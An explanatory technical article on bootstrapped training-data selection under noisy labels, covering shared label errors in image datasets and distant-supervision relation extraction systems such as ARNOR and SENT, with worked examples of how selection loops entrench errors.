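# Bootstrapped instance selection with noisy labels: how models that choose their own training data repeat common errors

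## Noisy labels and models that choose their own training data

Bootstrapped instance selection trains a machine-learning model on data in which some labels are wrong. The model trains on all the data, keeps the examples whose labels fit what it has learned, trains again on those, and repeats. Nobody has to recheck the labels by hand. The method works well when the errors are scattered at random, but much less well when many similar examples carry the same wrong label, because the model then learns the error as if it were a rule.

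CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs for testing image recognition, has 50,000 training images, 500 for each of 100 classes such as "snake", "streetcar" and "pine tree". For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel all of these images. Judged against the official labels, 40.2% of the new ones were wrong. A neural network trained on the official labels classified 76.7% of test images correctly, compared with 55.5% for the same kind of network trained on the workers' labels.

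Better-known datasets have the problem too. Researchers have compared image classifiers on ImageNet since 2012. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels were incorrect. Seven trained annotators worked through 50,000 images, and the team had to revise its guidelines repeatedly as new edge cases turned up. Checking the training set would take much more work, because it is more than twenty times as large.

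Discarding the suspect labels takes only computer time and can improve accuracy. *Confident Learning* (2019) used a model's own predictions to flag doubtful labels in the ImageNet training set, and reported that training without them could give similar or better accuracy from less data. A hand check of 500 flagged labels found a problem with 58% of them (an error, several valid labels, or a poorly defined class) and nothing wrong with the other 42%.

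### Scattered errors and shared errors

An example's given label is the label recorded in the dataset, which may be wrong. Its true label is the one it should have. How well a model can tell the two apart depends on what caused the errors.

Symmetric noise gives some examples a random wrong label, regardless of what they look like. With K classes and an error rate ε, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and receives each particular wrong label with probability ε/(K − 1). Researchers usually generate this noise by computer, so they can set the error rate exactly. At 40% symmetric noise, about 200 of the 500 snake images in CIFAR-100 would be mislabeled, with roughly two assigned to each of the 99 other classes.

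The workers' errors did not spread like that. They confused snakes and worms in roughly 20% of cases, so something like 100 snake images ended up as "worm". An error of this sort could still depend on the class alone, with every snake equally likely to become a worm. In instance-dependent noise the probability of an error depends on the example itself, so that similar examples tend to share the same wrong label. Some CIFAR-100 photographs of flatfish show a man holding the fish, and workers tended to label those "man". A flatfish photographed alone gives nobody a reason to write "man". (The given label here is wrong only by the official answer, since there is a man in the picture. Some part of the 40% is arguable in this way.)

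Wei and colleagues tested for this dependence on CIFAR-10, a related ten-class dataset that they had also sent out for relabelling. They sorted the images of each true class into five groups by visual similarity. If errors depended only on the class, all five groups would have the same mix of wrong labels. The groups did match when the team generated synthetic noise with the same class-to-class error rates as the human labels, but they differed with the human labels themselves (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶).

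Sometimes a shared error is more common than the correct label. For "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", the workers' most frequent label was wrong. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick asked ecologists to check the wildlife photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret", 48 show something else, nearly always a domestic ferret inside a house. The black-footed ferret is endangered, nocturnal and rarely seen, whereas pet ferrets are easy to photograph. If the training images follow the same pattern, a model has almost no correct examples of the class to learn from. Automatic labelling can also produce shared errors. One example is distant supervision, which labels sentences by matching them to facts in a database.

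### The selection loop

Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Learning under Label Noise with Iterative Noise-Filtering*, give a clear version of the selection loop. Its steps are:

1. Initial training: train a model on all examples with their given labels, and stop when accuracy on a separate validation set no longer rises.
2. Scoring: collect the model's predictions for every training example, averaged over several passes through the data, because predictions for wrongly labelled examples tend to fluctuate.
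3. Selection: keep a given label if it is also the model's top prediction, and drop it otherwise. The examples that keep their labels form the selected set.
4. Retraining: train again, using only the labels in the selected set.
5. Stopping: go back to scoring as long as validation accuracy improves. When it stops improving, return the best model so far.

On CIFAR images with symmetric noise, this procedure beat the previous best methods by up to 20 percentage points at very high noise rates. Part of the gain came from keeping the dropped images in training as unlabelled data. The validation labels were also noisy, but this did little harm because random errors in the validation set are unrelated to those in the training set. If both sets contained the same mistakes, a higher validation score could simply mean that the model was imitating them more closely.

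Other versions score examples differently. Many use the small-loss rule, which treats an example as correctly labelled if the model's loss on its given label is low. The loss is a number that grows as the model assigns that label less probability. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this principle a cornerstone of the field. Versions also differ in whether a decision is final. Nguyen and colleagues go back to the original labels in every round, so a label the model dropped early can return. In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) make each selection permanent, but they split the data in two, train on one half and score the other, so the network never scores a label it has just trained on.

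Two quantities describe how well a selection has gone. Selection precision is the share of the selected set whose given labels are true. Coverage is the share of all correctly labelled examples that enters the selected set. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists both as measures for methods of this kind, under the names label precision and label recall. They can move in opposite directions. Take 1,000 examples, of which 600 have true given labels:

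| | Selected | Of these, correctly labelled | Selection precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 600 | 480 | 80% | 80% |
| Round 2 | 400 | 360 | 90% | 60% |

The selected set is cleaner, but the model has lost 120 correct examples, and neither overall figure shows which ones. If one class had 20 correctly labelled examples and the selected set held 12 of them in round 1 but only 2 in round 2, coverage for that class would fall from 60% to 10%. Losing those 10 examples would barely affect the totals. A precision of 90% also doesn't show whether the 40 remaining errors are random or are all snakes labelled "worm".

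Chen and colleagues also worked out how precision depends on the kind of noise. They consider a network that has trained long enough to reproduce the errors in its half of the data, so that it calls snakes "worm" as often as the given labels do. An example in the other half passes selection when the network's prediction and its given label coincide. For the true label this happens with probability (1 − ε)². For a wrong label it happens only if the network and the dataset make the same mistake. Under symmetric noise such coincidences are rare, and

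precision = (1 − ε)² / [(1 − ε)² + ε²/(K − 1)].

If all errors in a class go to a single wrong label, coincidences are common, and

precision = (1 − ε)² / [(1 − ε)² + ε²].

Coverage is 1 − ε in both cases. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, precision is 95% for scattered errors and 69% for concentrated ones. With 60% wrong, it is 80% and 31%. In that last case, 40% of the labels were correct before selection, so the loop has made the data worse. The derivation assumes that errors are random within each class, which is not true of instance-dependent errors. Still, the same arithmetic should apply within any group of similar images that the network can distinguish from the rest of their class.

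### Why an early model can judge labels

A large network can eventually fit every label in its training set, including random ones. Once it has, its predictions match all the given labels and can no longer distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Using a network to select from its own training data therefore depends on what it learns before that point.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. On real images, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When the team replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns common to many examples,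 then memorise individual exceptions. A rough explanation is that each training step adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over many examples. Correctly labelled images of snakes all push the adjustment in much the same direction, while scattered wrong labels push it in many directions and largely cancel out.

According to Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), models trained with some wrong labels tend to learn consistent structure first and increasingly fit the wrong labels later. Their paper, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, studied memorisation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The effect can be strong in language models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some of which had false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all of the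 problems with false answers (5485 in this example), although those problems had never appeared with their correct answers in training. The models learned the false answers only later.

Models usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but not always. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that small networks fitted the wrong labels sooner when every training step used the whole dataset, both in modular arithmetic and on MNIST. Where early learning does occur, models first fit the label that is most common among similar examples. When errors are scattered, that label is the true one, which is why a low early loss can be evidence that a label is correct.

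### Where the name comes from

The word "bootstrapping" entered this literature from computational linguistics. Yarowsky's 1995 paper, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, aimed to separate the senses of ambiguous words without hand-labelled text. Its main example is "plant", which occurred 7,538 times. Sentences with "life" near the word supplied 82 examples of the living kind, and sentences with "manufacturing" near it supplied 106 examples of factories. The other 98% had no label. Training a classifier on these seeds revealed further clues, such as "animal" for the living sense and "equipment" for the factory. The algorithm then labelled the remaining sentences, added those labelled with high confidence to the training set, and retrained the classifier, repeating these steps until the sets stopped changing. The best version averaged 96.5% accuracy over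 twelve words, against 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. The algorithm could remove sentences from the training set if later evidence weakened their classification, which corrected most early mistakes. But Yarowsky warned that certain strong clues "may become entrenched" as signs of the wrong sense.

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, borrowed the word for a method that drops no examples. It changes what the network has to predict, mixing the given label with the network's current prediction. For class k the training target is

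β·tₖ + (1 − β)·qₖ,

where tₖ is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class, qₖ is the probability the network currently assigns to class k, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the given label counts. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy with this target, −Σₖ [β·tₖ + (1 − β)·qₖ] log qₖ. A "hard" variant replaces qₖ with 1 for the network's top class and 0 for the others. Suppose an image has the given label "worm", the network favours "snake", and β is 0.8. The hard target is then 80% worm and 20% snake. A lower β lets the network overrule more wrong labels and more correct ones. Reed and colleagues saw the danger, and remarked that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent".

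Yarowsky's algorithm adds labels to unlabelled examples, label mixing softens existing labels, and the selection loop keeps or drops labelled examples. All three train a model on data shaped by its own judgements. The statistical bootstrap is related only in name. It estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing random samples from a dataset, with replacement, and involves no such feedback.

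### Two failures

A model that helps to choose its own training data can err by accepting too much or by rejecting too much. In *Two Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe both problems in a widely used family of methods that filter labels and then fill the gaps with the model's own predictions. The filter removes some correct labels, and confident wrong predictions steer later training into what they call "a loop of self-reinforcing errors". Wrongly rejecting correct labels is hard to avoid because, as Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, ambiguous images with correct labels and images with wrong labels can both score as hard to learn. A cut-off on difficulty may therefore discard both.

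A model that chooses its own training data can therefore keep a wrong label because many similar examples share it, as with the pet ferrets. It can also discard a correct label because too few other examples resemble the labeled one, as could happen to the two real black-footed ferrets among them.

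## Selecting by frequent phrases: relation extraction

Relation extraction means finding facts in text. Given the sentence "Bill Lockyer was born in California", a program should extract the relation "place of birth" between Lockyer and California. Training such a program takes many sentences labelled with the right relation. Labelling them by hand is slow, so researchers often take the labels from a database. This produces shared errors, like the snakes labelled "worm". A system called ARNOR shows in detail how a selection loop handles them.

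### Labels from a database

In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) used Freebase, a database covering several thousand relations, to label text automatically, a method called distant supervision. A program finds sentences that name two things and labels each sentence with the relation Freebase lists between them, or "None" if Freebase doesn't link them. When Freebase lists California as Lockyer's place of birth, the program correctly applies the place-of-birth label to "Bill Lockyer was born in California", but wrongly applies it to "Bill Lockyer is an attorney general of California" as well.

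The errors repeat because the label depends only on the two names, whatever the sentence says. *Reducing Wrong Labels in Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (Takamatsu, Sato and Nakagawa, 2012) applied the method to more than 1.3 million Wikipedia articles. Over 6% of the sentences containing "[person] moved to [place]" were labelled "place of death". People often die in the place they moved to, so the same pair of names can appear in one sentence with "moved to" and in another with "died in", and the database gives both sentences the same label.

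Takamatsu and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let E₁ be the set of name pairs that appear with a phrase that really expresses the relation, and E₂ the set that appears with a phrase that doesn't. If the database lists the relation for a share a of the pairs in E₁, the share of E₂ that receives the wrong label is

a · |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₂|.

In their example, the correct phrase appears with six pairs, of which the database lists three, so a is 0.5. The other phrase appears with four pairs and shares two of them with the correct phrase, so 0.5 × 2/4 = 25% of its pairs get the wrong label. A phrase is given another phrase's label more often when the two share more pairs.

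Many earlier systems tried to avoid the problem by grouping all sentences that name the same pair into a "bag" and assuming that at least one of them expresses the relation. But 91.7% of the pairs in the Wikipedia data appeared only once, and for those pairs this is the same as assuming that every sentence expresses the relation. The assumption also often fails on news text. In *Reinforcement Learning for Relation Classification from Noisy Data*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that 53 of 100 bags they examined from a widely used set of *New York Times* sentences contained no sentence expressing the relation.

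### How ARNOR chooses its examples

In *ARNOR*, Jia, Dai and colleagues (2019) judged each example by its wording. An example is a sentence with one pair of names marked, and its phrase is the words between those names. Their training data came from the *New York Times* and contained 371,461 examples, of which 110,518 were labelled with one of ten relations and the rest with "None".

They began by looking at what an ordinary model learned from the raw labels. The model used attention, a set of weights, one per word and adding up to 1, that determine how much each word counts towards the prediction. Nearly all the weight fell on the two names and very little on the words that might express a relation. This is a reasonable thing to learn from labels that depend on the names alone, but it is useless for telling "was born in" from "is an attorney general of". ARNOR therefore trains the attention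 as well as the prediction. Its steps are:

1. Counting: for each relation, count the phrases that occur with that label, and keep the most frequent 10%, up to a maximum of 20.
2. Relabelling: change the label to "None" for every example whose phrase is not on the list for its relation.
3. Training: train the model to predict the labels and to attend to the listed phrases.
4. Scoring: give every training example a confidence score based on the model's attention.
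5. Extending the list: take new phrases from examples that score above a threshold, at most five per relation, then return to step 2 with the longer list.

ARNOR's loop stops when results on a separate development set no longer improve, usually after about five rounds. People labelled that development set, so the stopping point depends partly on human judgement, even though nobody checks the training labels.

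For step 3, the system builds a target for the attention. Each word in the two names and the phrase gets an equal weight, and every other word gets zero. Training adds a penalty to the usual classification loss when the model's attention departs from this target. The scoring in step 4 uses the same comparison, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ (target weight) · log(target weight / model's weight), c = 1/(1 + KL).

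KL measures how poorly one set of weights matches another. It is zero when they are identical and grows quickly when the model gives almost no weight to a word that has a high weight in the target. The score c converts KL to a number between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, which corresponds to a KL of 1.

In a long sentence containing "Lockyer was born in California", the target gives each of these five words a weight of 0.2. A model whose attention matches this target exactly has a KL of 0 and a score of 1. If the model instead puts 49% of its attention on each name and splits the remaining 2% evenly between "was", "born" and "in", the KL is about 1.68 and the score about 0.37, so ARNOR would not use this example as a source of new phrases.

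The selection loop of Nguyen and colleagues checks whether the model's prediction agrees with the given label, whereas ARNOR checks whether the model attends to the phrase. ARNOR's check is meant to keep the model from simply confirming the labels it has learned. But taken literally, the formula compares two sets of weights that don't depend on the given label once the phrase is fixed. A sentence containing "was born in" could therefore score well because the model attends to that phrase, even if the sentence were labelled "place of death".

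Step 2 can also turn correct labels into wrong ones. ARNOR keeps examples with unlisted phrases and trains the model to predict that they express no relation, even when a phrase does express the relation but is too rare to be listed.

### What each step contributed

Jia and colleagues labelled 1,024 test sentences by hand, used half for development and tested on the other half. They then added ARNOR's components one at a time. In the table, precision is the share of extracted relations that are correct, and recall is the share of relations in the test sentences that the model finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. These figures measure the trained model, while selection precision and coverage measure the data it trains on.

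| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the raw labels | 34.93 | 65.18 | 45.48 |
| + relabelling with the first phrase list | 70.95 | 40.57 | 51.63 |
| + attention training | 68.70 | 50.99 | 58.52 |
| + repeated rounds | 65.23 | 56.79 | 60.90 |

Most of the noise reduction came from the first phrase list, which doubled precision without any bootstrapping loop. But it also made the model miss more than a third of the relations it had been finding, because correct examples with unusual wording had been relabeled "None". Attention training recovered some of these relations. Jia and colleagues think some phrases are too rare for a model to learn to attend to them without help.

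The repeated rounds then raised recall by another 5.8 points and lowered precision by 3.5. The test half contained roughly 335 true relations, so the model made about 20 more correct extractions and slightly more than 20 additional wrong ones. The loop did recover rare wording, but the extractions it added were less reliable than those the model already had. These counts are small, and the paper gives one result per stage without reporting how much it would vary between runs.

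The recovered phrases are mostly sensible. For the relation between a parent and a child, the first list included "the son of" (7 occurrences) and "daughter of" (4), and the loop added "'s youngest son" (1). For the relation between a person and a company, the first list included "the chairman of" (68) and "chief executive of" (67), and the loop added "the vice chairman of" (2) and "the former chief executive of" (2). It also added "the oil minister of", which seems out of place in a list about companies. This may be a small case of semantic drift, in which a growing list moves away from its original meaning.

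To test the selection more directly, Jia and colleagues manually checked a sample of 200 training sentences containing 529 examples. They judged that only 213 of the examples, or 40%, had correct labels. ARNOR selected about 145 of these correct examples (68.13% coverage), along with about 45 wrong ones (76.37% precision). Selection therefore nearly doubled the share of correct labels but left out about a third of the correct examples.

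### Selection by reinforcement learning

ARNOR's main competitors learned what to select by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. Feng and colleagues trained a selector that goes through a bag of sentences and decides whether to keep each one. Its reward comes from a second model, the relation classifier. If B̂ is the set of kept sentences and r the bag's given label, the reward is

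(1/|B̂|) · Σ log p(r | x), summed over the sentences x in B̂.

The selector's reward is the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to the given label. If the selector rejects a whole bag, it receives the average for all the training data. The classifier then trains on the kept sentences, and the two continue to improve together. But the classifier has already trained on all the noisy labels before the selector starts, so the reward is high wherever the classifier has learned to reproduce the given label, whether or not that label is correct.

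*Robust Distant Supervision Relation Extraction via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Xu and Wang, 2018) used a different reward, the change in the classifier's F1 from one round to the next. Qin and colleagues measured F1 on validation data that also came from distant supervision and that the selector had filtered. A selector could in principle raise this score by removing the same awkward but correct sentences from both the training and the validation data. They limited how many sentences it could remove per round, which discourages wholesale deletion. They also assumed that correct examples of a relation clearly outnumber wrong ones. The hand-checked sample from ARNOR's data, in which 40% were correct, doesn't support this assumption.

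Jia and colleagues objected to this family of methods, including selectors trained against an adversary. Such a selector accepts a label when the model's prediction matches it. Because the model learned from the same distant supervision (DS) labels, the selector "might still fail when model predictions and DS-generated labels are both wrong". Chen and colleagues' formula for selection precision includes this coincidence, which shared errors make common.

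On ARNOR's test sentences, Feng and colleagues' system scored an F1 of 49.34, Qin and colleagues' scored 48.07, and ARNOR scored 60.90. The same kind of network without any selection scored 46.01. In the sample of 529 training examples, Feng and colleagues' selector had a coverage of 96.31% but a selection precision of only 40.58%. These percentages imply that it kept nearly all the examples, about 505 of the 529.

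Feng and colleagues' own earlier check gave very different results. Their selector kept 64 of 300 sentences, of which 45 were correct, and rejected 59 other correct ones, giving a selection precision of 70% and a coverage of 43%. The two checks used different samples and versions of the data, so they don't establish how good the method is, but they suggest that its behaviour depends heavily on the set-up.

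Feng and colleagues' reinforcement learning depends heavily on its starting point. When Jia and colleagues first trained the classifier on data cleaned with ARNOR's phrase list, then ran the reinforcement learning on the original noisy data, F1 rose from 49.34 to 57.89, closing about three quarters of the gap to ARNOR. *Posterior-regularized REINFORCE for Instance Selection in Distant Supervision* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) also gave such a selector outside knowledge, using 134 hand-written rules that matched nearly 4% of the training examples. With the rules, the selector performed better and trained faster.

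### When a frequent phrase is misleading

Jia and colleagues warned about other systems, but a version of their warning applies to ARNOR. ARNOR builds its first phrase list by counting how often each phrase occurs with a relation in the noisily labeled data, so a misleading phrase that occurs often can also get on the list.

For example, suppose "moved to" occurs 2,000 times between a person and a place, and 6% of those sentences, or 120, carry the label "place of death". If "died in" occurs 150 times and carries the label in 100 of them, ranking by count puts "moved to" ahead of "died in", even though 94% of the "moved to" sentences have some other label. The 6% comes from Takamatsu and colleagues, but the counts are invented. Once "moved to" is on the list, ARNOR keeps its wrong labels, trains the model to attend to it, and uses that model to look for more phrases. The published algorithm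 has no step for removing phrases from the list.

Jia and colleagues didn't measure how many phrases on their first list were misleading. Takamatsu and colleagues measured something similar on Wikipedia by checking by hand which phrases expressed each relation. They ranked phrases by the share of name pairs that carried the label, which is safer than using a raw count. When they kept about the top six phrases per relation, 75% of the chosen phrases were right, and the list contained 55% of all the right phrases. Their own model, which uses the overlap between name pairs to account for borrowed labels, raised these figures to 78% and 69%. ARNOR's news data and its simpler definition of a phrase could give different figures.

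### SENT: training on what a sentence does not express

Ma, Gui and colleagues (2021) argued in *SENT* that frequent phrases taken from noisily labeled text keep a model from learning the different ways a relation can be correctly worded. Their system uses no phrase list and instead changes the training, the selection rule and what happens between rounds.

Ordinary training raises the probability of the given label. SENT uses negative training: it picks other labels at random and lowers their probabilities. For an example labelled "place of birth", it might train the model that the sentence does not express "founder of a company". For a randomly picked label k, to which the model assigns probability pₖ, the loss is

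−log(1 − pₖ).

Most such statements are true even when the given label is wrong. With the 24 labels in Ma and colleagues' data, a random alternative to a wrong label has a 1 in 23 chance of being the true label. The model therefore takes longer to fit the errors, and it tends to keep assigning a low probability to the given label when that label is wrong.

SENT then removes examples whose given label has a low probability, using a separate threshold for each relation. The threshold is a quarter of the highest probability among that relation's examples. If a common relation reaches 0.9, its threshold is 0.225. A rare relation that the model has barely learned might reach only 0.2, so its threshold is 0.05; a threshold of 0.225 would remove all its examples. Removed examples get a new label if the model gives some relation a probability above 0.7. Relabeling also recovers sentences that express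 a relation but were labeled "None" because the database lacked the fact. Each round then starts with an untrained model, so what the previous model learned from bad labels can carry over only through the data.

SENT used the same basic type of network as ARNOR and reached a precision of 71.22, a recall of 59.75 and an F1 of 64.99 on ARNOR's test set, averaged over three runs. Adding word representations from BERT, a pre-trained language model, raised F1 to 69.42. On the 200 hand-checked training sentences, SENT's selection had a precision of 80% and a coverage of 88%. Most of the improvement over ARNOR is in coverage, which fits the argument about frequent phrases.

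Removing one component at a time had these effects:

| Version of SENT | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.22 | 59.75 | 64.99 |
| Without relabelling | 66.67 | 55.11 | 60.34 |
| One threshold for all relations | 58.46 | 49.23 | 53.45 |
| Same model carried through all rounds | 48.61 | 65.02 | 55.63 |
| Ordinary instead of negative training | 41.58 | 70.28 | 52.24 |

Carrying the same model from round to round lowered precision by about 23 points. Since the selection rule did not change, this is fairly direct evidence that a model's earlier mistakes influence what it accepts later.

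In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a bag contains three sentences that name the architect Ludwig Mies van der Rohe and the city of Chicago, all labelled "place of death". None of the sentences mentions his death, and SENT changed all three labels to "None". But one sentence says he lived in Chicago, so its label should have been "place lived".

Negative training does not fully prevent shared errors. If most sentences with a certain phrase carry the same wrong label, training will lower the probability of every other label, including the true one, far more often than that of the wrong label. SENT should still cope better than ARNOR with a phrase like "moved to", where the wrong label appears many times but on only a small share of the sentences. Ma and colleagues also tested SENT on a hand-labelled dataset in which they had replaced 30% of the labels, and it raised F1 from 41.3 to 58.7.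 This test was easier because they chose the examples to corrupt at random, which scattered the errors.

A later system kept ARNOR's phrase rule and its limit of five new phrases per round, but used GPT-2, a pre-trained language model, to extract names and relations together. In *Distantly-Supervised Joint Entity and Relation Extraction with Noise-Robust Learning* (2023), the first phrase list again raised precision, from 45.11 to 73.12, and cut recall from 75.19 to 48.86. The loop later raised recall from 55.80 to 66.49, while precision fell by less than one point. This is a better trade-off than ARNOR's, perhaps because the pre-trained model could already recognise rare phrases as similar to common ones. In the same paper, SENT scored less than three F1 points higher than ARNOR (62.99 against 60.20).

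### The task in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models have changed what counts as a good result. They can judge whether a sentence expresses a relation without having learned from the database labels. Rathore, Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Distantly Supervised Models with In Context Learning*, tested several systems on a newer version of the *New York Times* data. The two best of the specialised systems trained on distant labels scored an F1 of 42 and 43. GPT-4o, which had seen no examples of the task, scored 56. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller language model, scored 24 without training on the task and 55 after fine-tuning on the distant labels. (ARNOR and SENT were not in the comparison, and their earlier scores come from a different test set.)

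The noisy labels were still useful. The correct relation was among one specialised system's top five predictions about 85% of the time. Rathore and colleagues gave GPT-4o these five candidates, each with a sentence from the noisy data that the system rated as a clear example, and GPT-4o's F1 rose to 63. Some of the remaining errors occurred because GPT-4o tended to choose the system's first candidate.

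Keinan, Cohen and Tsarfaty (2026), in *HeRE*, compared five ways of cleaning distant labels for Hebrew Wikipedia. One, which closely resembles the selection loop's basic test, trains classifiers on part of the noisy data and keeps an example from the rest if they predict its given label. The best of these classifiers scored an F1 of 0.751 on 500 hand-labelled examples. Since 61.4% of those examples were correct, keeping all of them would have scored 0.761. On a second set of 500, used only for this evaluation, the classifier scored 0.652 and keeping everything scored 0.684. F1 favours a rule that accepts everything, and a filter with a lower F1 may still raise selection precision, but this is a poor result for the most resource-intensive of the five methods.

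Asking a language model directly worked much better. Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model, scored 0.915 on the first set and 0.844 on the second. GPT-5.4 scored 0.921 on the first. For their final dataset, Keinan and colleagues kept only the labels on which three open models agreed. These labels covered 58% of the examples, with a precision of 0.899 and a recall of 0.934.

Keinan and colleagues also trained a model to predict missing facts from the extracted ones. It did better with the cleaned facts than with a random selection of the same size, but best with the full, uncleaned set, which covered more. Cleaned datasets still contain many errors. *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) checked several for consistency and found 51,671 invalid facts in one with 1.7 million. A version of similar size from *DOREMI* (2026), a method that uses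 a limited number of human labels for rare relations, had 29,799 invalid facts.

Some of the old shared errors also remain after the change of method. One Hebrew passage describes a South American football tournament with clubs from Brazil and Venezuela. The database label was "borders", which is true of the two countries, but the passage is only about football. Most of the models Keinan and colleagues tested still accepted the label.

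## Why errors persist from one round to the next

A selection loop can stop changing while the examples it has selected still contain many errors. Once the model's predictions match every label it trains on, another round changes nothing, even if a third of those labels are false.

### An example with 710 sentences

Suppose a dataset contains 710 sentences that each name a person and a place, and the label for each sentence comes from a database. Many people grow up where they were born, so many "grew up in" sentences get the label "place of birth".

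| Phrase | True label | Labelled "place of birth" | Labelled "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was born in" (400 sentences) | place of birth | 360 | 40 |
| "grew up in" (300) | None | 210 | 90 |
| a rare phrase for birth (10) | place of birth | 9 | 1 |

In total, 251 of the given labels are wrong. For each phrase, the model predicts the label that occurs most often with that phrase, or "None" if it has seen the phrase fewer than 20 times. The loop keeps an example if its given label matches the prediction.

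The model predicts "place of birth" for both common phrases and "None" for the rare one, so the loop keeps 360 + 210 + 1 = 571 examples.

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 710 | 571 |
| Labels that match the model's predictions | 80.4% | 100% |
| Wrong labels | 35.4% | 37.0% |

The loop has removed 40 wrong labels from the "was born in" sentences, but also the 90 correct labels on "grew up in" and the nine correct labels on the rare phrase. Each phrase has only one label in the remaining 571 examples, so a model trained on them makes the same predictions and keeps the same examples. Returning to all the original labels in every round, as Nguyen and colleagues do, makes no difference here, because the model rejects the same 90 correct labels again.

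Now suppose that only 120 of the 300 "grew up in" sentences have the wrong label. The model predicts "None" for the phrase, and the loop keeps 541 of the 710 examples. It removes 160 of the 161 wrong labels, but it again discards the nine correct labels on the rare phrase.

The result changes abruptly at 150 wrong labels on "grew up in". With 149, the loop keeps 512 examples, one of them wrongly labelled. With 151, it also keeps 512, but 152 are wrongly labelled. A real network would change more gradually and could use other words in the sentence, but it would have the same problem wherever it could not separate the wrongly labelled examples from similar ones.

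### Fixed points

A selected set is a fixed point of the loop if a model trained on it selects exactly the same examples again. The 571 examples are one fixed point in the first dataset, but there is at least one other. If the loop had started with the 90 correct "grew up in" labels and without the 210 wrong ones, the model would have learned "None" for that phrase. When it checked all 710 original labels, it would have kept the 90 and rejected the 210, leaving 451 examples, only one of them mislabeled. That set is also a fixed point. The loop reaches the worse set of 571 because it starts with all the data, in which most of the "grew up in" labels are wrong.

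In this example the model starts from scratch in every round, so errors persist only through the labels. In a neural network they can also persist through the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes a network that assigns electric charges to ions and then trains on some of its own assignments. Its designers reset all the weights after each round because the weights might otherwise encode inaccurate early labels, which would then reinforce themselves. SENT starts each round with an untrained model for the same reason.

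How long a model trains in each round can also affect whether errors persist. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model repeatedly labelled speech for emotion and prominence (which words the speaker stresses). With 50 passes through the data per round, the F1 score of its prominence labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in one test. With ten passes, the labels stayed much more accurate. Shorter training leaves a model less time to fit the mistakes in its latest labels. Neither precaution would help with "grew up in", because a new model learns that error from the data straight away.

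### Better agreement without better labels

Yarowsky's algorithm for separating word senses starts from a few labelled sentences and adds its own labels to the rest. Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, asked what quantity such a loop improves. For each example x, let φₓ(j) be 1 for the label j that the example currently has and 0 for all other labels. If the example has no label yet, φₓ(j) is 1/L for each of the L possible labels. Let πₓ(j) be the probability that the model gives to label j. The quantity is

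H = −Σₓ Σⱼ φₓ(j) log πₓ(j).

For labelled examples this is the ordinary training loss. Each round has two steps, and each step changes one side of the comparison:

1. Training: keep the labels fixed and change the model so that its predictions fit them better.
2. Labelling: keep the model fixed and give each example the label that the model considers most probable, which is also the label with the lowest loss.

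Training can raise the loss on unlabelled examples, but Abney proved that labelling them then lowers it by more than training raised it. H therefore falls in every round until it reaches a critical point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement.

The proof applies to a modified version of Yarowsky's algorithm, and Abney could not prove that the original lowers H. In the modified version, a labeled example must stay labeled, although its label can change. The algorithm must also label an example as soon as the model scores any label above the others, whereas Yarowsky waited for high confidence. The training step must improve the fit whenever possible.

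The true labels do not appear in H and enter only through the starting examples, whose labels never change. Suppose the loop relabels the 700 sentences with the two common phrases instead of dropping any. At first, a model that predicts each phrase's labels in the proportions found in the data has an H of about 313, using natural logarithms. The loop then labels all 700 sentences "place of birth" and retrains, which lowers H to 0 but raises the number of wrong labels from 250 to 300. Labelling every "grew up in" sentence "None" instead would also give an H of 0, with no wrong labels. Because both labellings give the same H, minimising H cannot favour the true one.

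Abney also studied a stricter measure, K, which is low only if every clue in a sentence predicts the sentence's label on its own. K can reach zero only if no chain of shared clues connects two starting examples with different labels. K still measures consistency, so if a group of sentences shares no clues, even indirectly, with any starting example, all of them can take the same wrong label without raising K.

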